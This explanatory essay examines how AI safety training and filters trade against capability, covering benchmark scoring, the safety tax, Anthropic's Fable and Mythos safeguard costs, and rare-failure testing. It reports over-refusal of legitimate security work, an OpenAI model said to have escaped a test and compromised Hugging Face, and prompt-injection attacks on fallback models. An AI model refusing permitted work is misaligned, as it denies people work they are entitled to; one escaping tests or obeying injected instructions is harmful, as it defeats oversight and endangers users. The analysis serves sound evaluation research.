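Some benchmarks combine both kinds of error in a way that favours one end of the curve. R-Judge asks a model to label 571 records of what AI agents (systems that act through software tools) did as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are right, and recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is

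2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that five of 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of safe and unsafe records that a model labels correctly, so the constant program scores only 0.5.

Averaging several benchmarks can cause the same problem. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench's hard subset, which rewards answering benign ones (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusals and only one directly penalises over-refusal, so a model can raise its average by refusing more requests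 of all kinds.

Such correlations across models can be unstable. Among the first seven models Wang and colleagues tested, those better at recognising safe records on R-Judge tended to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

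### Is the tradeoff inherent?

By definition, a system on the frontier can't become safer without losing performance. The dispute is whether safety training must therefore reduce performance in practice, or better methods can still improve both.

Definitions of the alignment tax, also called the safety tax, differ on whether safety training must reduce performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as general performance that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice", which assumes a loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts only an actual fall in reasoning performance, so the tax can be zero.

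#### The safety tax in reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They retrained all the weights of s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, puts a short fixed thought before each refusal, while the other, SafeChain, has the model reason at length first.

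| Version | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model much safer, but the model then reasoned worse than it had before any reasoning training. DirectRefusal's fixed, short thoughts may have taught the model to stop thinking too soon.

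The drop in accuracy differed widely between two other models. Training on SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by only 1 point and cut its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8 points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues trained on safety examples alone, whereas the InstructGPT team had mixed in general data, so their results show that this method can lower scores substantially but don't establish that every method does.

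#### Agents that act too soon

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on ToolEmu, a set of 144 agent tasks with simulated tools. Most requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose, scoring 1 out of 3 for safety and 3 out of 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked for the dose, scoring 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

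The training method was direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two outputs. Plaut trained some models for safety, some for helpfulness and some for one after the other, and measured how much of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

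On average, 84% of the safety gain persisted after helpfulness training. For example, if safety training alone gave a safety score of 2.5 and helpfulness training alone gave 1.5, 84% persistence would mean a score of 2.34 after both. Helpfulness gains almost disappeared when safety training came second, with an average persistence of 4% or 11% depending on the training setting.

Across all the training runs, safer models tended to be less helpful. A straight line accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training for both goals at once gave a result near the same line and did not clearly improve both.

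The training therefore moved these models along a tradeoff curve, but the tasks don't require a tradeoff, because an agent that looks up the missing information and then acts safely can get full marks on both scales. GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, against 2.25 and 1.39 for Llama 3.1 8B before Plaut's training. Plaut used only one benchmark and one training method, and had fewer examples for the combined goal. Plaut also could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, which would also make safety seem persistent.

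#### Training fewer weights

Several teams have tried to lower the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning. Mou and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps all the original weights fixed and adds a small number of new ones. They trained three models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

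| Training | Successful jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.05% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.05% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| All weights, safety and general data | 16.25% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.80% | 69.5% | 70.2% |

LoRA dominated the mixed training across all seven tests, which also included two more sets of jailbreaks, a test of conversation and a test of programming. It didn't dominate training all the weights on safety data, which stopped nearly every jailbreak but lowered the mathematics score by 11 points.

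On Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA cut the jailbreak success rate from 18.3% to 0.45% with similarly small losses. Mistral 7B lost more, with its knowledge score falling from 56.8% to 53.4% and its conversation score falling by 5%. None of the seven tests measures over-refusal directly, so the LoRA versions might also refuse more harmless requests that sound alarming.

Mou and colleagues argue that LoRA mostly changes the weights in directions that the original weights use little, so it interferes less with existing skills. But Plaut also used LoRA and still found a tradeoff. A likely reason is that the two studies measured different things. A model can learn to refuse jailbreaks without changing how it does algebra. In ToolEmu, which Plaut used, each task is scored for both safety and helpfulness, and an agent that stops to ask a question has not yet finished the task.

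#### Safe completions

OpenAI changed the goal of the training instead. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, note that o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, fully answered a neutrally worded question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge but refused a blunter request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI rewarded safe and useful answers rather than correct refusals:

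reward = helpfulness × safety, each from 0 to 1.

When the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, a response that gives dangerous instructions and scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety earns nothing. A bare refusal might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal with safe alternatives might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. This scoring rewards the model for giving as much help as it safely can.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with safe-completion training and one with refusal training, that were meant to be otherwise identical. People then compared how the two models answered 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal model's in 30%, with ties in the rest. Helpfulness rose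 a lot and safety did not fall, which is good evidence that the curve shifted.

GPT-5 also beat o3 on both measures, but the two models differ in many other ways. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to prompts about biological risks, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

In the controlled comparison, an automatic grader rated slightly more answers to malicious prompts about illicit activity as unsafe, though Yuan and colleagues think these unsafe answers were mostly less severe. Helpfulness here includes warnings and safe alternatives, so a higher score doesn't always mean that users got what they asked for. The experiments used safety-related prompts, so they do not show whether the training affected skills such as mathematics.

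### A search for a frontier

Companies that can't change a model's weights can still search for good combinations of instructions and filters. Abdulkadir (2025) tried this with Mistral-7B in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*. Four safety instructions, each on or off, and three filter settings gave 2⁴ × 3 = 48 configurations. Abdulkadir tested each configuration on 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreaks and 50 benign requests. These are the results with all four instructions off.

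| Filter | Malware requests with harmful result | Jailbreaks with harmful result | Benign requests with harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 98% | 42% |
| "Mild": blocks scores of 0.5 or more | 44% | 90% | 22% |
| "Strict": blocks scores of 0.8 or more | 38% | 90% | 32% |

The filters' names are reversed, because the "strict" filter's threshold of 0.8 blocks less than the "mild" filter's 0.5. The "strict" filter still scored 6 points better on malware, which would be impossible if both had filtered the same answers. But the model wrote new answers for each configuration, and 6 points is only three requests out of 50, so the difference is probably due to chance.

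Abdulkadir then used Optuna, a program that chooses each new configuration based on earlier results. It minimised a weighted score, with weights of 0.4 for malware, 0.4 for jailbreaks, 0.1 for harmful results on benign requests and 0.1 for delay. The full grid required 48 × 150 = 7,200 answers. Optuna's 24 trials required 720, plus 750 to retest the best five, and found configurations about as good as the grid's best.

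The method is useful, but this search couldn't find the frontier between safety and usefulness because its objective doesn't penalise a system for refusing harmless requests. The benign column counts answers that a classifier flagged as harmful, not refusals.

The search also used the same classifier as filter and judge. If the judge used a threshold of 0.5, the "mild" filter had already replaced every answer that would have failed. In that case, the remaining failures must be the filter's standard refusals, which the classifier scored together with the harmful prompt. A better search would measure over-refusal, use a separate judge and test the winning configuration on new requests, since the best of 48 noisy scores is probably partly due to luck.

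### Safety scores that track capability

A safety score can also rise because the model has become more capable overall, even if its safeguards haven't changed. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warned that developers could present such gains as progress on safety. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on standard capability tests into a single score, using the direction along which the models differed most (the first principal component). They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

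| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attacks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

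For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues recommended reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

When a safety score correlates highly with capability, an improvement in that score would probably have come with a more capable model anyway, so it is weak evidence about the developer's safety work. The improvement still has value, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect.

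Later studies support the warning more for tests of knowledge and judgement than for tests of behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between MMLU, a general knowledge test, and balanced accuracy on R-Judge, where models only judge records. The correlation between general knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents will use dangerous tools, also found little relation between capability and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among both the most capable and the least safe models it covered.

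A correlation between safety and capability can also have another cause. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where general knowledge scores were higher (a correlation of −0.47). Removing each model's and each language's average weakened the correlation to −0.03, so models were not safer in the languages where they scored unusually well.

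Very low capability can also distort safety scores, which is one reason to report the two together, as *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) recommends in its title. When Mou and colleagues trained all of Mistral 7B's weights on safety preferences alone, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 56.7% to 0.05%. But the model's MMLU score also fell, to 0.16%, well below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing.

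## What safeguards cost when the weights stay the same

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards. If both take the same test under the same conditions, any difference between their scores comes from the safeguards or from chance. Comparing models from different companies can't isolate the effect of safeguards in this way.

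The safeguard cost is the performance a system loses because of its safeguards, with everything else held fixed. It doesn't include capability lost in safety training or needless refusals built into the weights, because the versions with and without safeguards share the same weights.

### The formula

Let r be the share of tasks on which the filters intervene. On those tasks, let u be the average score of the unfiltered model and v the average score of whatever replaces its answers. On all other tasks, both systems have the same average score, w. Then

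unfiltered score = r × u + (1 − r) × w

filtered score = r × v + (1 − r) × w,

and subtracting the second from the first gives

safeguard cost = r × (u − v).

Suppose the filters intervene on 8% of tasks, and the unfiltered model would have solved 70% of those. If a fallback solves 45% of the affected tasks, the filters lower the overall solve rate by 0.08 × (70 − 45) = 2 percentage points. If the system refuses all of them, it solves none, and the rate falls by 5.6 points.

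A tester can't use the model's overall average for u, because filters don't choose tasks at random. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the fallback, Claude Opus 4.8, did some or all of the work. The 5-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the fallback, because the tasks were different and the intercepted ones may have been harder for any model. Running Mythos 5 on the intercepted tasks would have supplied u, but independent testers couldn't do this because Anthropic had not released the model to the public.

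In Anthropic's June 2026 system card, *claude fable 5*, Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 on tasks that did not trigger its classifiers, and about as well as Opus 4.8 on tasks that did. The safeguards therefore lowered its score on a given test by roughly the share of tasks that triggered them, multiplied by Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on those tasks.

Because scores run from 0% to 100%, the formula also implies that the drop in the average score can't exceed r. If filters intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions, as Anthropic reported for Fable 5, the average success rate per session falls by less than 5 points. Testers can use this limit when they have records of the interventions but no unfiltered model to compare with.

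In 324 runs of Fable 5.1 on Toolathlon, a test of office work and other jobs that require software tools, Anthropic recorded 11 in which the fallback model, Opus 4.8, did some or all of the work and 4 that the filters ended. At worst, all 15 runs failed because of the filters, which lowered the score by 4.6 points (15/324). At best, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 11 runs that Fable 5.1 would have failed, and the 4 ended runs would have failed anyway, so the safeguards raised the score by 3.4 points (11/324). A gain is plausible because Opus 4.8 scored 79.9% when it did the whole test, slightly above Fable 5.1's 77.8%.

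### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic published scores for both versions on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Many are science and engineering problems. All the models in the table ran in Claude Code at maximum effort.

| System | Score | Runs per task | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% | 10 | 660 |
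| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 15 | 990 |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% | 15 | 990 |
| Fable 5 | 42.0% | 15 | 990 |

The safeguards lowered the score by an estimated 5.1 points (60.9 − 55.8), or about 3.4 of the 66 tasks. That is more than half of Mythos 5.1's 8.6-point lead over Opus 5. A footnote on the launch page, which paddo quotes, attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The estimate therefore applies to an older set of filters, and the reduction may be smaller with the updated ones.

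Many combinations of r and u − v would produce the same 5.1 points. The filters could have intervened on 7 tasks and lowered the score on those by 48 points, in which case an engineer would find most jobs unaffected and a few done badly. They could also have intervened on half the tasks and lowered the score on those by about 10 points, which would make a large share of the engineer's work somewhat worse.

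It is also unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was completely unfiltered, because the system card describes it in one place as having more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1 and in another as having none. If some filters were on during the test, the 5.1 points measure only the performance lost to Fable's additional safeguards.

#### How certain the gap is

A standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. Anthropic gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points for these scores. From this, paddo concludes that the gap is real, but a difference between two scores contains the random errors of both. If each error is 2 points and they are independent, the standard error of the difference is

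√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points.

The gap is then 5.1/2.8, or about 1.8 standard errors, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 10.6 points.

Using the number of runs gives a slightly more precise figure. If each run is an independent trial, the standard errors are

Fable 5.1: √(0.558 × 0.442/990) ≈ 1.6 points

Mythos 5.1: √(0.609 × 0.391/660) ≈ 1.9 points,

and the gap is about 2.1 standard errors, with an interval from 0.2 to 10.0 points. So the result is on the border of what testers usually call statistically significant. The scores alone are compatible with a cost of almost nothing and with one of 10 points.

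Two other facts make it more likely that the safeguards really reduce performance. Anthropic, which has the records of every run, attributes the gap to interventions. The earlier pair differed in the same direction, with 45% for Mythos 5 and 42% for Fable 5.

Results for each task would reduce the uncertainty a great deal. Where the filters never intervened, the two systems are identical, so any difference between their scores is noise and a tester can ignore it. Suppose the filters intervened on 10 tasks, and these account for the whole gap. On those tasks, the gap is 3.4/10, or 34 points. Mythos 5.1 attempted them 100 times and Fable 5.1 attempted them 150 times, so the standard error is at most

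√(0.25/100 + 0.25/150) ≈ 6.5 points.

The same gap would now be more than 5 standard errors. The tester would have to include all runs of the 10 tasks, not only those where a filter intervened, because a filter may be more likely to trigger on long or unusual runs. With both systems' results on the same tasks, the tester could also use paired statistics, which remove the effect of some tasks being harder than others.

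Task-by-task results would also show what kind of work triggered the filters. Paddo argues that the loss was entirely needless because the benchmark covers subjects such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs, none of which is cybersecurity. That is plausible, and Anthropic's description of the filters as less precise supports it. But the system card lists these subjects as areas of emphasis, not as everything the benchmark covers, so a few of the 66 tasks may have resembled security work.

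Even a precise figure for these 66 tasks might not apply to other work. If 5 of 66 randomly chosen tasks triggered the filters, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of similar tasks that would do so would be 3% to 17%. The benchmark's designers may have included two or three more or fewer such tasks than another team would have, which alone could double or halve the measured performance loss.

#### From one version to the next

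The measured performance loss from safeguards rose from about 3 points at version 5 to 5.1 points at version 5.1. The difference is well within the random error, but the formula gives a reason to expect an increase even if the filters don't change, because interventions reduce performance more when the main model improves and the fallback doesn't. Suppose the filters intervene on 10% of tasks and the fallback solves 30% of them. If the main model would have solved 45% of those tasks, the loss is 1.5 points. If its successor would have solved 61%, the loss is 3.1 points.

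The same comparison is possible at version 5.2, because Anthropic again describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model. A customer with access to both could run its own tasks on each and measure the difference in performance.

### Counting fallback answers or counting failures

In the formula, v depends on what happens after a filter intervenes and on how the tester scores it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. With Opus 4.8's answers to those tasks counted, Fable 5 still came first with a score of 64.9, 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8's own score.

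Fable 5 may well have ranked above Opus 4.8, its fallback, only because its score included Opus 4.8's answers to intercepted tasks. If every task had equal weight and Opus 4.8 solved 60% of the intercepted ones, those answers added 0.08 × 60 = 4.8 points to Fable 5's score. That is more than Fable 5's lead, so it would have ranked below Opus 4.8 if interventions had counted as failures.

Vals AI's two sets of scores show how much the rule can matter.

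| Test | Fallback answers counted | Refusals counted as failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 points |

Fable 5 ranked second on GPQA Diamond under one rule and 94th under the other. The overall index hardly changed, so someone who read only the index would have missed a severe problem for scientists.

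If Vals AI scored the same answers in two ways, the filters intervened on between 37.6% and 44.4% of GPQA questions. The lower limit is the difference between the two scores, which consists of questions that the fallback answered correctly. The upper limit is the share left after subtracting the 55.6% of questions that Fable 5 itself answered correctly.

Nobody outside Anthropic could test the unfiltered model, but from these results we can bound how much the safeguards lowered the score for two kinds of customer with the same filters. For a customer with a fallback, the safeguards lowered the score on this test by at most 6.8 points, because the unfiltered score can't exceed 100%. For an API customer who had not set up a fallback, they lowered it by between 37.6 and 44.4 points, assuming that the unfiltered model would have done at least as well as Opus 4.8 on the intercepted questions.

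Anthropic has used both rules in its own tests. On AutomationBench, Fable 5 scored zero on blocked tasks, according to the Anthropic system card. When safeguards intervened in Fable 5.1's run, a fallback completed the task. paddo's account differs from the system card in applying the zeros to Fable 5.1 as well.

Fable 5 scored 17.1% on AutomationBench and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Some of the 14-point gain could come from the change in what happened after an intervention, rather than from a better model or filter. Separating these causes would require knowing how many interventions occurred in each run.

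#### One intervention in a long task

An agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task, and a filter can intervene on just one of them. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation, the fallback completed at least one turn in 72% of attempts, but fewer than 1% of all turns.

The performance loss still can't exceed r, but r is now the share of attempts with any intervention, so the limit is 72 points, which is too high to be useful. The share of turns with an intervention doesn't limit the loss, because if the fallback makes a serious mistake in one turn, the main model may build on it for the rest of the task. An intervention might also make little difference, if the fallback only wrote a routine command. To measure the loss on long tasks, a tester has to run both versions and compare the finished work.

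Testers can also find it hard to tell which model produced an answer. Claude Code recorded each switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also argues that a score without the classifiers would measure a system the public can't use, while a score with them can go out of date because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time. Both points are correct, but there is still reason to publish both scores. The score with the classifiers, if dated, measures what customers get, and the score without them is needed to work out how much of any shortfall is due to the safeguards.

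### Safety effects of the fallback

Rerouting a request to a fallback model affects the safety of the answer as well as its quality. Let r be the share of harmful requests that filters reroute, a the rate at which the main model would have complied with those requests, and b the rate at which the fallback complies with them. Rerouting changes the overall harmful compliance rate by r × (b − a). Suppose filters reroute 60% of harmful requests, and the main model would have complied with 2% of those while the fallback complies with 5%. Rerouting then raises the overall rate by 1.8 percentage points, whereas refusing the same requests would have lowered it by 1.2 points.

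The fallback models answer some requests that the main model would refuse, and this lowered the system's measured alignment. In Anthropic's alignment tests, which cover behaviour such as deception or cooperation with misuse, Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, according to paddo's account of the system card. The main model's weights were the same in both systems, so this is fairly strong evidence that the fallbacks caused the difference.

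Anthropic also tested resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or file. Paddo gives the results for Fable 5.1, which was tested with the production safeguards on, so the fallback handled many of the requests.

| Test | Share sent to a fallback | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 95% | None on the 369 requests Fable 5.1 answered |
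| Coding, stronger attacker | 64% | All on the fallback; none on 2,826 direct answers |
| Computer use | Not given | 21 of 29 on a fallback |

The results are consistent with Paddo's conclusion that the safety mechanism is the weakest part of the system, but they don't prove it. The filters send the more suspicious requests to a fallback model, so Fable 5.1's clean record could be partly due to easier requests. The computer-use result is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of requests went to a fallback. If it was 72%, we would expect fallbacks to account for about 21 of the 29 successful attacks even if all the models were equally robust.

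Again, there are no results for the unfiltered model, Mythos 5.1, on the same attacks. If it resisted the attacks that succeeded against the fallback, rerouting made the system less robust. On a separate external benchmark of prompt injection, fallbacks handled 23% of Fable 5.1's attempts and apparently did no harm, since Fable 5.1 was the most robust model Anthropic had tested on it.

Developers send dangerous-looking requests to a weaker fallback model partly because its help is less useful to an attacker. Opus 4.8 may therefore do less harm than Mythos 5.1 even if it complies with harmful requests more often. This reasoning fails for prompt injection, where the victim is the user and the attacker only needs the agent to obey. A fallback model for agents should therefore be at least as resistant to prompt injection as the model it replaces.

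### Computation and ordinary refusals

Filters add computation even to requests they never block. Sharma and colleagues' filters added 23.7%, so a company running them on a fixed number of computers could serve about 81% as many answers as before (1/1.237).

Cunningham and colleagues' first exchange classifier needed about 1.5 times as much computation as those filters, and their final system needed a fortieth of that, so its overhead is about

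23.7% × 1.5/40 ≈ 0.9%.

The company could now serve about 99% as many answers. The new system flagged about 5 conversations in 10,000, while the older filters caused about 38 extra refusals in 10,000. However, the two studies sampled different traffic and did not count exactly the same thing.

These figures show that developers can greatly reduce a filter's drawbacks without removing it, but not that they can do so to the same extent for every filter. Cunningham and colleagues' system detects help with weapons of mass destruction, which few users ask about. Ordinary programming and security work overlap much more with what a cybersecurity filter is meant to catch.

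The extra computation a safeguard uses can also be expressed as a loss of performance, since it could have let the model think for longer. On GDPval-AA, which rates models by comparing their work on professional tasks in pairs, Fable 5.1 scored 1853 at maximum effort. At the next level down, it scored 1835 with about 25% fewer output tokens, a difference Anthropic reports is within the confidence interval. If computation is roughly proportional to output, the lower setting with a 23.7% overhead would use 0.75 × 1.237, or about 93%, of the computation used at maximum effort without the overhead, with no measurable loss of performance.

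Saving tokens by reducing effort is a less favourable trade at lower effort settings. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, going from maximum to high effort cut token use by 47% but lowered the rating from 1694 to 1611. A user who already works at a low setting to save money is less able to offset a safeguard's overhead by reducing effort further.

### The cost to security teams

Under this formula, the performance loss can vary widely between customers. Suppose filters reroute 3% of a typical customer's tasks and 60% of a security team's, and that in both cases the main model would solve 70% of the rerouted tasks and the fallback solves 50%. The typical customer's overall solve rate then drops by 0.6 percentage points and the security team's by 12.

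Security professionals began complaining soon after Fable 5's release. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO that routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics was automatically rerouted. In *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) argues that such refusals send analysts back to working by hand, while attackers can choose open-weight models with few restrictions.

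Bianco's main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from a test and compromised Hugging Face's systems. When the company asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, the model refused. The company then lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

The example shows that a refusal at a bad moment can disrupt work, and that the result may be a delay instead of a lower score. If the second model eventually did the work, a benchmark with no time limit would not have recorded the delay. But one incident doesn't show how often this happens. It's also unclear whether a filter or the model's own training caused the refusal. If training caused it, comparing two versions with the same weights would not have detected the problem, because both would have refused.

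Bianco also claims that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders now accept restrictions without getting much in return. To apply the formula here, a team should score the restricted system on the team's own tasks, including the fallback's answers, and compare that with the score of the best unrestricted model it could use. A restricted model that is far ahead on the tasks it accepts may still be the worse choice for a team whose tasks it usually reroutes.

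Anthropic accepts that its filters block harmless work, but defends them as a response to risk. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* argues that, without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5's cybersecurity capabilities to cause serious damage. In the Fable 5.1 system card, the company wrote that it chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable. Anthropic described the wider margin for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, as temporary while it worked to reduce false alarms.

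The company has also changed which work it restricts. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 lets all customers look for vulnerabilities in source code, but requests for exploits, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and analysis of compiled programs still go to Opus 4.8. By version 5.2, Anthropic had expanded the programs through which security and biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos. Access lowers r for those organisations without changing the filters for anyone else.

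How well these programs work for defenders is unclear. Paddo mentions one online commenter who claimed to be in the cybersecurity program and still found Fable unusable for writing rules to detect attacks, but this is an anecdote from around the launch of version 5.1. Bianco recommends that security teams record how often models refuse their requests. A team that also recorded which model answered, how long the work took and whether the result was usable could estimate how much safeguards hinder its own work, which may be very different from the 5.1 points lost on Terminal-Bench.

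## Estimating the probability of rare safety failures

A test with a few hundred harmful requests can distinguish a system that answers 5% of them from one that answers 1%, but not a system that fails once in 10,000 requests from one that fails once in 10 million. Over 100 million requests, the first of these last two would fail about 10,000 times and the second about 10 times. Engineers who assess aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems have worked on this problem for decades, and much of their theory also applies to language models.

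### Failure probability and the operational profile

The failure probability is the chance that a request from a system's real use produces a safety failure. It depends on how often each kind of request occurs. Engineers call the probability distribution of the requests a system meets in use its operational profile. If P(x) is the share of use that consists of request x, and F(x) is the chance that the system fails on x, then

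failure probability = Σ P(x) × F(x),

summed over all possible requests. In a conventional program F(x) is usually 0 or 1, because the same input gives the same output. A language model can answer the same request safely nine times and harmfully the tenth, so F(x) can be anything in between.

Suppose a system fails on 1 in 1,000 cybersecurity requests and 1 in a million of all others. If 0.5% of the public's requests concern cybersecurity, the probability that the system fails on a request from the public is 0.005 × 0.001 + 0.995 × 0.000001, or about 6 in a million. For the same system at a security firm where 70% of requests concern cybersecurity, the probability is about 700 in a million.

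A harmful compliance rate therefore gives the probability of failure only for requests like those tested. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 Thinking broke the rules in 0.0559% of cases on OpenAI's internal safety benchmarks, and converts this to over 500 failures per million queries. That conversion is correct if all the queries resemble those in the benchmarks. If only 1 in 10,000 real requests does, such requests would cause about one failure per 18 million queries overall. Harmful answers to ordinary requests would add to that rate.

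The number of known faults is an even worse guide. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Similarly, a team that finds and blocks 100 unusual jailbreaks may hardly change the failure probability. Most safety benchmarks are closer to what Zhao calls debug testing, which looks for faults to fix, than to acceptance testing, which samples from the operational profile to estimate how often the system will fail.

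### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws n independent requests from the operational profile and sees no failures. If the failure probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on its failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, 100 million requests would produce about 30,000 failures, though the true number could be far lower, even zero.

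To show that a deployment of N requests should produce less than one failure on average, a tester needs an upper bound on the failure probability p that is below 1/N, which takes 3N tests without a failure. A single failure in n tests raises the upper bound on p from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The rule also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. The GPT-5 judge that Hu and colleagues tested detected only 47.9% of harmful cases. If people check everything such a judge flags and confirm no failures in 10,000 tests, the bound is 3/(10,000 × 0.479), or about 6 in 10,000. Running more tests lowers this bound, but only if the estimate of the judge's miss rate is right.

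### The limits of testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains why testing alone can't establish extremely low failure rates. It considers a flight system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and a good estimate needs several failures.

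An alternative is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. The flight system would need a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵. If the trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

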